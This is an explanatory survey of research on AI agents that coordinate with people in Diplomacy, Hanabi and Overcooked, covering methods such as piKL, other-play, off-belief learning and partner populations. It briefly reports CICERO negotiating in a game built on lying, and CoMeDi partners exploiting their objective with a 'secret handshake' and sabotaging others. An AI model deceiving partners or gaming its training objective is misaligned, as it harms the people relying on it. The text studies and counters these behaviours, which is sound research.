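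DORA, a self-play program, had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in the full game with agents other than itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diplodocus, an agent for the version in which players can't send messages. Diplodocus used piKL during self-play, and the human clone stayed fixed throughout. The games it learned from were therefore between strong but fairly human-like players, and it used them to learn how to evaluate positions.

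Diplodocus also uses different penalties for other players and for itself. On most turns it treats each player's $\lambda$ as equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, which covers styles from nearly unrestricted to very human-like. It then picks its own move with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so it plays close to a best response to players modeled as roughly human and of varying skill.

The researchers held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The table ranks the agents among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

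| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with piKL, stronger penalties | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with piKL, a wider range of penalties | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the ten-point gap between BRBot and DORA is good evidence that human data helped, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is too small to show that piKL was better than a plain best response. The evidence for piKL is stronger in games among artificial agents, where the two Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all picked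 a Diplodocus version as the strongest. All three also picked a Diplodocus version as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

The full game of Diplomacy adds private conversations, in which players can lie. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's CICERO, the first agent to reach human level in the full game. Its designers had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of them with messages. They trained a language model on the 12.9 million messages, and they trained a clone to predict players' moves from the board and the conversation.

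Such a clone is brittle because it can learn misleading links between what players write and what they do. CICERO therefore predicted moves with piKL, which combines the clone with a planning step. If England promised to withdraw a fleet, the clone rated withdrawal as more likely, and the planning step assessed whether England would gain by breaking the promise. CICERO then chose a plan for itself and its partner, and the language model wrote messages to fit that plan. Filters removed many of the messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

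CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who weren't told that a particular game included an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Some of its messages contradicted its plans. It also considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not the relationship over the whole game. Negotiation turns lasted only five minutes, and the researchers suspect this helped its mistakes go unnoticed.

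A high score in Diplomacy reflects skill at beating opponents as well as working with allies, so a game in which all players share one score gives clearer evidence about cooperation.

### Hanabi with human partners

Hu and colleagues applied piKL to Hanabi in three stages. First, they used planning to improve the clone and to produce partners of different skill levels. They then trained a best response to those partners, with a small penalty that favoured human-like moves when the alternatives were almost equally good. Finally, the agent planned during play to avoid serious blunders in unfamiliar situations.

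In Hu and colleagues' first experiment, 56 people of varying skill played with the piKL agent, with a plain best response to a clone, and with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. They averaged 17.18 points with the piKL agent, 16.73 with the plain best response and 14.54 with the human experts. The difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error. But when the participants were experts themselves, they averaged 23.14 with the human experts and 19.29 with the piKL agent. Hu and colleagues think experts do well together because they share a few well-known sets of conventions.

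In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 with the piKL agent and 21.21 with the plain best response, a difference with a p-value of 0.097. As in the Diplomacy tournament, piKL scored higher, but not by enough to show clearly that it is better than the simpler method.

### Building the Hanabi challenge bots

Dizdarević and colleagues used similar methods to make test partners that other researchers could share. Their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge is based on 147,621 games from the website hanab.live, of which 101,096 had two players and 46,525 had three. They first trained clones on the games. Starting from the clones' parameters, they then trained the bots in self-play to minimise

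$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi_H\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which rewards good play, and the second term penalises drift away from the clone. They made two bots for each game size, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

The two-player bots averaged 22.55 and 22.97 when playing with copies of themselves, 3 to 4 points more than the clones. The three-player bots averaged about 21, which was 14 to 16 points more than the three-player clones, and almost never scored zero. The bots predicted human moves a little less accurately than the clones did, at 63% against 67% in the two-player game. They gave hints about as often as people did and had roughly as much information about the cards they played.

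The researchers also trained a three-player agent without the penalty, and it averaged only 3.99 with its own copies. Alongside two of the bots it averaged 6.93, compared with 18.92 for the original clone. The clone was unreliable, but it still followed the conventions that the agent trained without the penalty had lost.

Entrants to the challenge receive 3,079 of the games. The organisers set this limit to encourage methods that need little human data, since most real tasks have no large archive of recordings. The bots stay on the organisers' server so that entrants can't train against them. Each entrant registers in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts the moves in games the organisers kept private.

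| Method | Human games used | Average with the two-player bots | Average with the three-player bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a penalty | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

The last row is outside the competition and shows how the same method performs with far more data. The comparison favors it somewhat, because the bots came from the same collection. Even so, the first results suggest that current methods make poor use of a small set of recordings. The best two-player entrant used no human data.

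### What human data offers and what it costs

An agent can learn from human recordings which of many workable conventions people use, which it can't work out from the rules. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Agents that invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they trained.

The main drawback is that this method needs a lot of data. Carroll and colleagues needed only 16 games per kitchen, but they had to design the clone's inputs by hand and train separate agents for each kitchen. Yang and colleagues wanted one model that would work in new kitchens. They started the clone from the parameters of a strong self-play agent because they assumed that people act more like experts than like random players. The clone could then use the scarce recordings to learn how people differ from an expert. In tests with simulated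 partners, agents trained on these clones did best, while agents trained on ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the need for recordings. For example, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied population of simulated partners.

Recordings also reflect the skill and conventions of the people who played. In the games Hu and colleagues used, from the website BoardGameArena, players averaged 15.88 points. Two-player teams in the hanab.live collection averaged 23.09, although that collection contains no games with a score of zero. All the hanab.live games follow a published system called the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that play still varies widely, because players learn and combine different parts of the system.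 Even so, a high score with these bots is weak evidence of how an agent would do with a beginner who doesn't know the system.

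## Training without human data by avoiding arbitrary conventions

Designers who have no recordings of human play can look for a learning rule that keeps agents from relying on arbitrary choices, so that separately trained agents are compatible. Researchers who take this approach hope that people will find the agents' play easy to follow, because people also have to work out how to play with a stranger.

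Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate the aim with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. Both receive the number in the cell where their choices meet:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1\\ -2 & 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

A pair that trains together will settle on action 1 or action 2 and score 2 points. If half of all pairs settle on each, players from different pairs will average 0, because they match half the time and lose 2 points otherwise. Action 3 guarantees 1 point. Nothing in the rules favors action 1 over action 2, so designers who can't consult each other do best if their agents all choose action 3.

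### Other-play

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues based on the lever game, makes this reasoning part of training. It starts from the game's symmetries. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged:

$$P(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(\mathbf a))=P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a),\qquad R(\phi(s),\phi(\mathbf a))=R(s,\mathbf a),$$

with the players' observations relabelled to match. In the three-action game, swapping the names of actions 1 and 2 for both players gives the same table. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 symmetries. The numbers on the cards are not interchangeable, since a 1 has to come before a 2.

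A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If $\pi$ plays its newest card after a red hint, and $\phi$ swaps red and blue, then $\phi(\pi)$ plays its newest card after a blue hint. Other-play looks for the joint policy that scores best when one of its two players is relabelled at random:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, all equally likely. In the three-action game, always choosing action 1 now scores $(2-2)/2=0$ and always choosing action 3 scores 1.

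Hu and colleagues argue that this is the best rule for all designers to share. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes their score, so the quantity that other-play maximises can also be written with two independent relabellings:

$$\mathbb E_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]=\mathbb E_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_2(\pi^2))\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average score of two designers who each break ties at random. If the game comes without labels, a learning rule cannot favour one relabelled version of a policy over another, so the designers should expect this score. Other-play maximises it, and neither designer can gain by switching to another rule while the other keeps using other-play.

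Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in this argument, which assumes that only one policy maximises the objective. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a game where that is false. Two players choose between two identical levers, see what the other chose, and then choose again. If they matched in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so both habits score equally under other-play, and an agent that learned one will fail to match an agent that learned the other. With three levers the problem disappears, because players who matched can still repeat, and players who didn't can both move to the one lever that neither has used.

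Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play becomes optimal if the designers also agree on a rule for breaking such ties. They found this unsatisfying, because an agreed tie-break is the kind of arbitrary convention the research was meant to avoid. They suggested changing the problem so that designers may share high-level ideas about training but not code, parameters or random seeds.

Other-play requires only a small change to self-play. In every practice game, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling, so in Hanabi one agent's red may be the other's blue. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" stops working, and the agents have to find signals that still work after the relabelling.

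Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of several methods, varying the random seed and the network. All the methods averaged about 24 points in self-play. In cross-play, the standard method averaged 2.52 and other-play raised this to 15.32. The researchers also tried training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable or safe to discard. The cross-play average was 17.65 with this extra task alone and 22.07 when it was combined with other-play. Some agents still invented codes that relabelling could not break. For example, one used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

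They then ran a small test with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent from earlier work. Participants averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points from games in which the team lost all its lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

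This is good evidence that the other-play agent was the better partner for these people, though other-play may not explain the whole difference, because the agents came from separate training projects. The self-play agent had averaged a respectable 20.99 in cross-play with agents whose training differed only in the random seed, but that success did not carry over to playing with people.

### Enforcing symmetries and learning them

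Random relabelling encourages an agent to treat symmetric situations alike but doesn't guarantee it. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built that guarantee into the network. Their method runs the network on several relabelled versions of a situation, converts each output back to the original labels, and averages the results. Applied with ten relabellings to agents already trained with other-play, it raised their average Hanabi cross-play score from 15.32 to 16.48. Averaging would have had no effect on a fully symmetric network, so other-play had left some asymmetry.

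Both methods need a list of the game's symmetries, which are hard to find in a large game. *Expected Return Symmetries* replaces the list with learned transformations. The method trains a set of self-play agents and freezes them. It then swaps two actions and learns a matching change to the observations that keeps the agents' scores high. The resulting transformation may not be a true symmetry of the game, but it turns one good policy into another, and an agent can use it to train by other-play.

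In Hanabi, agents trained with 11 of these learned transformations averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents trained with the same base algorithm and all 120 colour relabellings. The method worked much less well in one OvercookedV2 kitchen, where cross-play scores rose from 6.7 to 15.8 but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two narrowed mainly because the agents got worse at self-play.

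### Off-belief learning

Symmetries cover only some arbitrary conventions. For example, the rule "a hint about a 3 means discard your oldest card" treats all colours alike, but a stranger would not guess it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the source of such conventions, which is the meaning that players read into each other's actions.

The Cat and Dog game illustrates the method. Alice can signal with the light, which loses no points, or remove the wall, which loses 5, and Bob's guess wins or loses 10. In this version, Alice can also stop the game for 1 point, and Bob can stop it for 0.5 points instead of guessing.

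With an agreed code, the light is worth 10 points. Without one, Bob guesses right half the time and scores 0 on average. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, and all of them learned a code. When the researchers mixed the pairs, about half the combinations scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

Off-belief learning makes different assumptions about the past and the future. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed starting policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random. It expects everyone to follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. Bob's reasoning comes first:

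1. Bob sees that the light is on. A random player would be as likely to turn it on for a cat as for a dog, so the light tells him nothing. A guess is worth 0 on average, and he stops the game for 0.5.
2. If the wall is gone, Bob can see the animal. This information doesn't depend on Alice's reasons for removing the wall. He guesses correctly and earns 10.
3. Alice expects Bob to act in this way. The light is worth 0.5 to her, stopping is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth $10-5=5$. She removes the wall.

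Every pair of players that follows this reasoning scores 5, no matter who trained them. Hu and colleagues call the result an optimal grounded policy, one that does as well as possible using only information from the game itself.

The split between past and future is essential. If Alice looked for the best response to a random partner, she would expect Bob to choose at random even after he saw the animal, so she would stop the game for 1 point. Agents trained this way did that in the experiments. When the researchers trained more agents as best responses to those agents, the new ones immediately adopted an arbitrary light code.

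In symbols, let $B_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)$ be the probability that the full history is $\tau$, given what player $i$ has seen and the assumption that everyone has followed $\pi_0$. Then

$$Q(a\mid\tau^i)=\sum_{\tau}B_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)\,Q^{\pi_1}(\tau,a),\qquad \pi_1(a\mid\tau^i)\propto\exp\!\big(Q(a\mid\tau^i)/\eta\big),$$

where $Q^{\pi_1}(\tau,a)$ is the expected score from taking action $a$ and following $\pi_1$ afterwards. The temperature $\eta$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best action.

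Hu and colleagues proved that these equations have a single solution for any $\pi_0$ and any positive $\eta$, provided the players take turns. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last move, the values are unique because they depend only on the rewards and on beliefs that $\pi_0$ has already fixed. Those values determine the values on the move before, and so on back to the start. In self-play, by contrast, the beliefs depend on the policy the agents are still learning, and this circularity lets different codes sustain themselves.

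A policy with no conventions wastes information, since a sensible partner's actions usually mean something. To use that information, the method can repeat the process with $\pi_1$ in place of the random policy. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level-1 player, who shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, for example, the level-2 agent infers that the partner has seen a problem with it. A level-3 agent interprets actions as those of a level-2 player. These meanings are derived level by level from the rules of the game, so in theory every training run produces the same ones.

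The table gives the average scores in two-player Hanabi. The clone is a bot that imitates people from an online games site. Of the other two test partners, one is an agent that relies mostly on colour hints and the other is an agent that relies mostly on number hints.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the clone | With the colour-hint bot | With the number-hint bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
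| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 4.05 | 22.81 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 13.21 | 10.83 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 18.74 | 15.99 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 20.68 | 15.61 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 |

Level 1 scored almost 21 points without any conventions. It had information on both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards it played. The largest gain with the clone came at level 2, and later levels added little. After level 2, the agents also became worse partners for the number-hint bot as they improved with the colour-hint bot, so they seem to have been moving toward a particular style. Other-play's high score with the number-hint bot means little, because that bot was itself an other-play agent.

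The method has practical drawbacks. In large games, the program first trains a model to predict the hidden cards on the assumption that earlier moves were random. It then draws possible hands from the model and simulates the next turns from them, which requires a simulator that can start from any position. Small errors can also build up from level to level. In Cat and Dog, separate runs began to diverge at the higher levels because some situations rarely came up in training.

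The theory also fails when players move simultaneously. Designers can put the moves in an artificial order and hide each one until the round is over, but the second player then assumes that the first moved at random. Muglich and colleagues point out that in the game with three levers and two rounds, such agents choose at random, whereas other-play finds the best strategy.

K-level reasoning, a simpler method, comes close to off-belief learning in Hanabi. It trains a chain of agents, starting from a random player, in which each agent is a best response to the one below. This approach failed in Cat and Dog, and Hu and colleagues could not make it work in Hanabi when they developed other-play. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained all the levels at the same time instead of one after another, and the average cross-play score rose from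 17.17 to 22.14. A final agent trained as a best response to the whole chain reached 23.29 and averaged 16.59 with the clone. The method needs neither known symmetries nor control over the simulator.

Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to partners that keep changing and that act fairly randomly early in training. An agent can't infer much from such a partner's actions, so it has to rely more on information from the game itself. This suggests that randomness alone might prevent many arbitrary codes.

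### Strong entropy regularisation

Forkel and colleagues tested this idea with ordinary self-play. Many reinforcement learning programs give the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random, so that it explores. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the policy,

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid\tau))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tau)\log\pi(a\mid\tau),$$

which is highest when all actions are equally likely. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Researchers had usually kept it small, because a random player scores badly.

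Training can come to rest only at a policy that satisfies

$$\pi(a\mid\tau)\propto\exp\!\big(Q_\pi(a\mid\tau)/\alpha\big),$$

where $Q_\pi$ is the value of an action when everyone follows $\pi$. With a small $\alpha$, several policies can satisfy this, each with its own code. Forkel and colleagues proved that above some threshold there is only one. It must also respect every symmetry of the game, because relabelling it would otherwise produce a second solution.

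That one policy may be too random to play well, so the researchers make it greedy after training, meaning that it always takes its most probable action. The policy gives higher probabilities to actions with higher values, so this is the action that works best with a noisy partner. In the three-action game, suppose the partner chooses actions 1 and 2 with probability $p$ each. Action 1 is then worth $2p-2p+(1-2p)=1-2p$, and action 3 is worth 1. Any noise of this kind makes action 3 the most probable action, and the greedy policy then always chooses it.

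In two-player Hanabi, raising the coefficient $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the greedy agents' cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while their self-play score hardly changed. The previous best cross-play score was 24.30, from a variant of off-belief learning. With three players, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28. Designers don't have to agree on the exact coefficient, since agents trained with different values were almost perfectly compatible when both values were high and close together. One two-player training run took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for six levels of off-belief learning.

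The proof assumes that the program stores a separate set of probabilities for every possible history and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. It therefore does not cover neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental. Forkel and colleagues had earlier claimed a proof for ordinary training with noisy estimates, but they found a mistake and withdrew that part.

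Some games also need a reliable partner, which strong randomness prevents. In the researchers' version of Cat and Dog, stopping the game earns 1 point. If Alice loses 3 points for removing the wall and Bob always guesses, with probability $q$ of being right, she should remove it when $20q-10-3>1$, which means $q$ is above 0.70. Agents trained with a high $\alpha$ learn to do so. If she loses 8 points instead, $q$ has to be above 0.95. Removing the wall is still the best plan for two careful players, since it earns 2 points, but Bob is too erratic during training for Alice to discover this. With less randomness, the pairs invent codes again.

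Forkel and colleagues had the same problem in Yokai, a card game in which players group face-down cards by colour. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when $\alpha$ was so high that the agents could barely learn to play.

### Agreement among machines and agreement with people

By late 2025, separately trained agents could work together almost perfectly in two-player Hanabi. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues published scores for several of these methods with partners that play more like people. These partners were Will-Hanabi, a bot that members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow the published H-Group conventions, and the bots that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on human games.

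| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, original version, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, later version, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High entropy added almost 9 points in cross-play, but its average with the human-trained bots was 2 points below that of plain self-play. The plain agents varied so much that this 2-point difference could be chance. The three methods with high cross-play scores rank in the opposite order when paired with the human-trained bots. The two versions of off-belief learning differ by only half a point in cross-play but by almost 5 points with the bots. They use different learning algorithms as well as different numbers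 of levels, so the table can't show which change lowered the score with the bots.

The theory helps to explain this pattern, because a proof that every run reaches the same policy doesn't imply that a person would understand the policy. In Hanabi, agents can give number hints a secret meaning without breaking any symmetry between colours. If the learning algorithm leads every run to the same secret meaning, cross-play will be nearly perfect, but a human partner still won't understand the hints. Off-belief learning restricts such meanings more tightly, at least at its lower levels, because they must derive from the hints' literal content.

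All four methods did badly with the Will-Hanabi bot, which averages 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself. An agent has little chance of deriving the H-Group conventions from the rules. This limits the whole approach, because people often coordinate using what they have learned together, and the approach rules out such knowledge.

Supporters of the approach reply that compatibility between training runs is a necessary first step. If agents trained separately by the same method can't work together, there is little reason to expect them to work with strangers. The method that scored best with the human-trained bots had high cross-play and was trained without human games. It did about as well as the best response to a clone that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on the small set of recordings they released.

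The reply is more convincing for training methods than for individual agents. One self-play run may happen to learn habits that suit people even if other runs of the same method do not, and the wide spread among the plain self-play agents suggests that some were much better partners than others. But a designer can find the good ones only by testing them with people or with a stand-in for people, which brings back the need for human data. Cross-play is therefore an easy way to reject a training method, but it does not help much in choosing between methods that have already passed.

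The human-trained bots are also an imperfect substitute for people, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that validating them ultimately requires direct play with people. Among the studies of these methods, only the original other-play experiment included human participants, and it had 20.

Hu and colleagues name two human habits that off-belief learning doesn't capture. People discard cards predictably so that their partners can plan around it, and they adapt to each other during a game, sometimes settling on a new convention. To learn to adapt this way, an agent needs experience with partners who play differently from itself.

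## Training with many partners and many settings

Designers who have no recordings of people can create such partners in simulation. They build a partner population, which is a set of simulated partners with different habits and levels of skill, and train the agent as a best response to the whole set:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\pi_p\sim\mathcal P}\big[J(\pi,\pi_p)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the population, and each practice game uses a partner $\pi_p$ drawn from it. Symmetry methods try to keep arbitrary conventions out of an agent's play, whereas this approach teaches the agent to cope with many of them. If half the partners swerve left and half swerve right, the agent does best by watching its partner and swerving to match. The approach works with people if their habits are close enough to those of some partner in the population.

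### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues, at DeepMind, introduced a simple version in 2021 that later studies use as a baseline. Fictitious co-play has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random seed. Each run lasts a billion steps, and the program regularly saves a copy of the agent, called a checkpoint. Keep three checkpoints from each run: the untrained agent, the finished agent, and the one whose score came closest to half the final score.
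2. Freeze these 96 partners so that they stop learning. Train a new agent with them, picking a partner at random for each game.

The new agent has to do all the adapting because frozen partners can't change to suit it. Its network has memory, so its next action can depend on what the partner did earlier in the game.

Agents trained from different seeds learn different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a kitchen. The checkpoints differ in skill. An untrained agent acts at random, and a half-trained one can do parts of the job but is slow or unreliable. Human beginners make mistakes for other reasons, but they also leave steps undone and often get in their partner's way. The checkpoints require no extra training because the first stage produces them anyway.

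Including the 64 unfinished partners in training mattered a great deal. When paired with a human proxy, agents trained with all 96 partners formed teams that delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents trained with only the 32 finished partners. With an untrained partner in place of the proxy, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

More self-play runs also helped, up to a point. The average score with the human proxy rose from 8.4 soups with 4 runs to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128. The researchers chose 32 runs based on this comparison, so a little human data influenced the design, although the agents never trained on it.

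Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games across the five standard Overcooked kitchens, with partners from every training method. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had trained together, or a best response to a clone of human play (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred it to all three, though the evidence was weak for the best response to a clone (p = 0.047).

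The agent's behaviour helps to explain the result. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Some participants noticed that certain partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside.

The win over human data is less conclusive than it looks. The clone in this study learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues had recorded about 16. A later study with a similar comparison found the opposite.

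### Making partners differ on purpose

Fictitious co-play relies on chance to produce different conventions, and two seeds may well lead to the same one. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, proposed a method, MEP, that pays partners for being different. Let

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

be the average policy of the $n$ partners. Each partner still practises with its own copy, but the reward for taking action $a$ becomes

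$$R(s,\mathbf a)-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

The second term is large when few members of the population would take that action. Suppose two partners reach a junction. If both always go left, the average probability of "left" is 1 and the bonus is zero. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, each direction has an average probability of one half, and each partner earns $\alpha\log 2\approx 0.69\alpha$. Two partners that both choose at random earn the same bonus on average, so the bonus encourages random play as well as distinct styles.

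Zhao and colleagues also changed the second stage so that the agent trained more often with partners who are hard to work with, since an agent that maximises its average score may neglect them. In tests with people, the agent scored higher on average over five kitchens than fictitious co-play did, and about the same as two people playing together. However, their version of fictitious co-play used only 10 self-play runs, and the scores for plain self-play agents paired with people came from Carroll and colleagues' earlier study.

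Partners can also choose different actions without following different conventions. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot may work together perfectly well. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh therefore measure difference by cross-play in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced a method called CoMeDi. It adds partners one at a time. In outline, a new partner $\pi_n$ maximises

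$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\lambda\,J(\pi_n,\pi_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is a partner already in the population. The new partner gains by playing well with its own copy and loses by being compatible with the others.

The new partner can exploit this objective by learning a secret handshake, such as turning around at the start of the game, and sabotaging anyone who doesn't return it. Its cross-play score is then low even if it cooks the same way as everyone else. CoMeDi counters this with mixed play, which puts the new partner in situations that arise from play with others and rewards it for cooperating from there. An unfamiliar opening is then no longer a reliable signal to sabotage the game. Sarkar and colleagues report that an agent trained with these partners did better with people in Overcooked than agents trained with earlier methods and reached the level of expert human players.

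### Sampling partners from a generative model

All these populations are finite lists. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replaced the list with a model that can produce new partners without limit. The method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. An encoder $q$ turns a recorded game $\tau$ into a code $z$ of 16 numbers that describes the player's style. A decoder $p$ predicts the player's next action from the code and the game so far. Training maximises

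$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_t)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a code drawn at random from that distribution is likely to produce a sensible partner. The program draws a new code for every practice game, and many of the resulting partners have styles that fall between those in the original data.

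The recorded games can come from simulated partners, people or both. With both, the researchers first train the model on simulated games and then fine-tune it on a small set of human games. They also encode the human games, compute the average code $\bar z$, and sample partners near that average instead of from the whole range.

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new variant called Multi-strategy Counter. In the new variant, the cooks can make onion or tomato soup but ruin a dish if they mix the ingredients. The table gives the average scores with people.

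| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: original / with GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter: original / with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 / 58 | 34 / 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 / 72 | 27 / 35 |
| MEP | 76 / 81 | 64 / 88 |
| Clone of human play | 54 / 60 | 85 / 78 |
| MEP and human games combined | – / 91 | – / 93 |

The generative model raised the score of every simulated population, although the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. It helped less with human games alone, probably because there were so few. The combined version had the highest average in both kitchens, but in the harder one its lead over a plain best response to a clone was well within the margin of error.

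That plain best response also beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found. Liang and colleagues used a smaller population, with 24 partners from 8 self-play runs instead of 96 from 32. Even so, a small set of human recordings can be more useful than a simulated population, especially in a kitchen with many possible strategies.

CoMeDi's low score in Multi-strategy Counter shows that a population can fail to learn an obvious strategy. When one partner makes onion soup and the other makes tomato soup, they can get the kitchen into a state that nobody can fix. CoMeDi's safeguard against sabotage discourages such states, so its population never learned to use tomatoes. A generative model trained on that population didn't learn to use them either.

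### Varying the kitchen

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went back to ordinary self-play but gave the agent a different kitchen in each practice game. If $J_m$ is the score in kitchen $m$ and $\mathcal M$ is the distribution of kitchens, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb E_{m\sim\mathcal M}\big[J_m(\pi,\pi)\big].$$

Jha and colleagues argue that training in many kitchens helps an agent work with new partners, even though it only ever trains with its own copy. An agent trained in one kitchen can memorise a sequence such as "walk to the third square from the left and interact", which is useless when the pots move. When the kitchen keeps changing, the agent has to learn what the task requires and how to keep out of its partner's way, and those skills carry over to other partners.

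Their generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, ingredients and serving areas at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens that the cooks can use. The researchers removed the five standard kitchens from training and used them as a test. Agents trained on the generated kitchens still had higher average cross-play scores in the standard kitchens than agents trained in those kitchens, including fictitious co-play agents. In another 100 new kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero.

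The researchers also gave some agents 100 million extra training steps in a single kitchen. These agents improved in that kitchen but got worse in new ones.

In a study with 80 people in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, the agents trained across kitchens scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. E3T is a self-play method that adds random actions to the partner's play and trains the agent to predict its partner's next move, and it had the advantage of training in the test kitchens. People nevertheless rated the agents trained across kitchens more highly and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents lose some points because they give way even to people who are playing badly.

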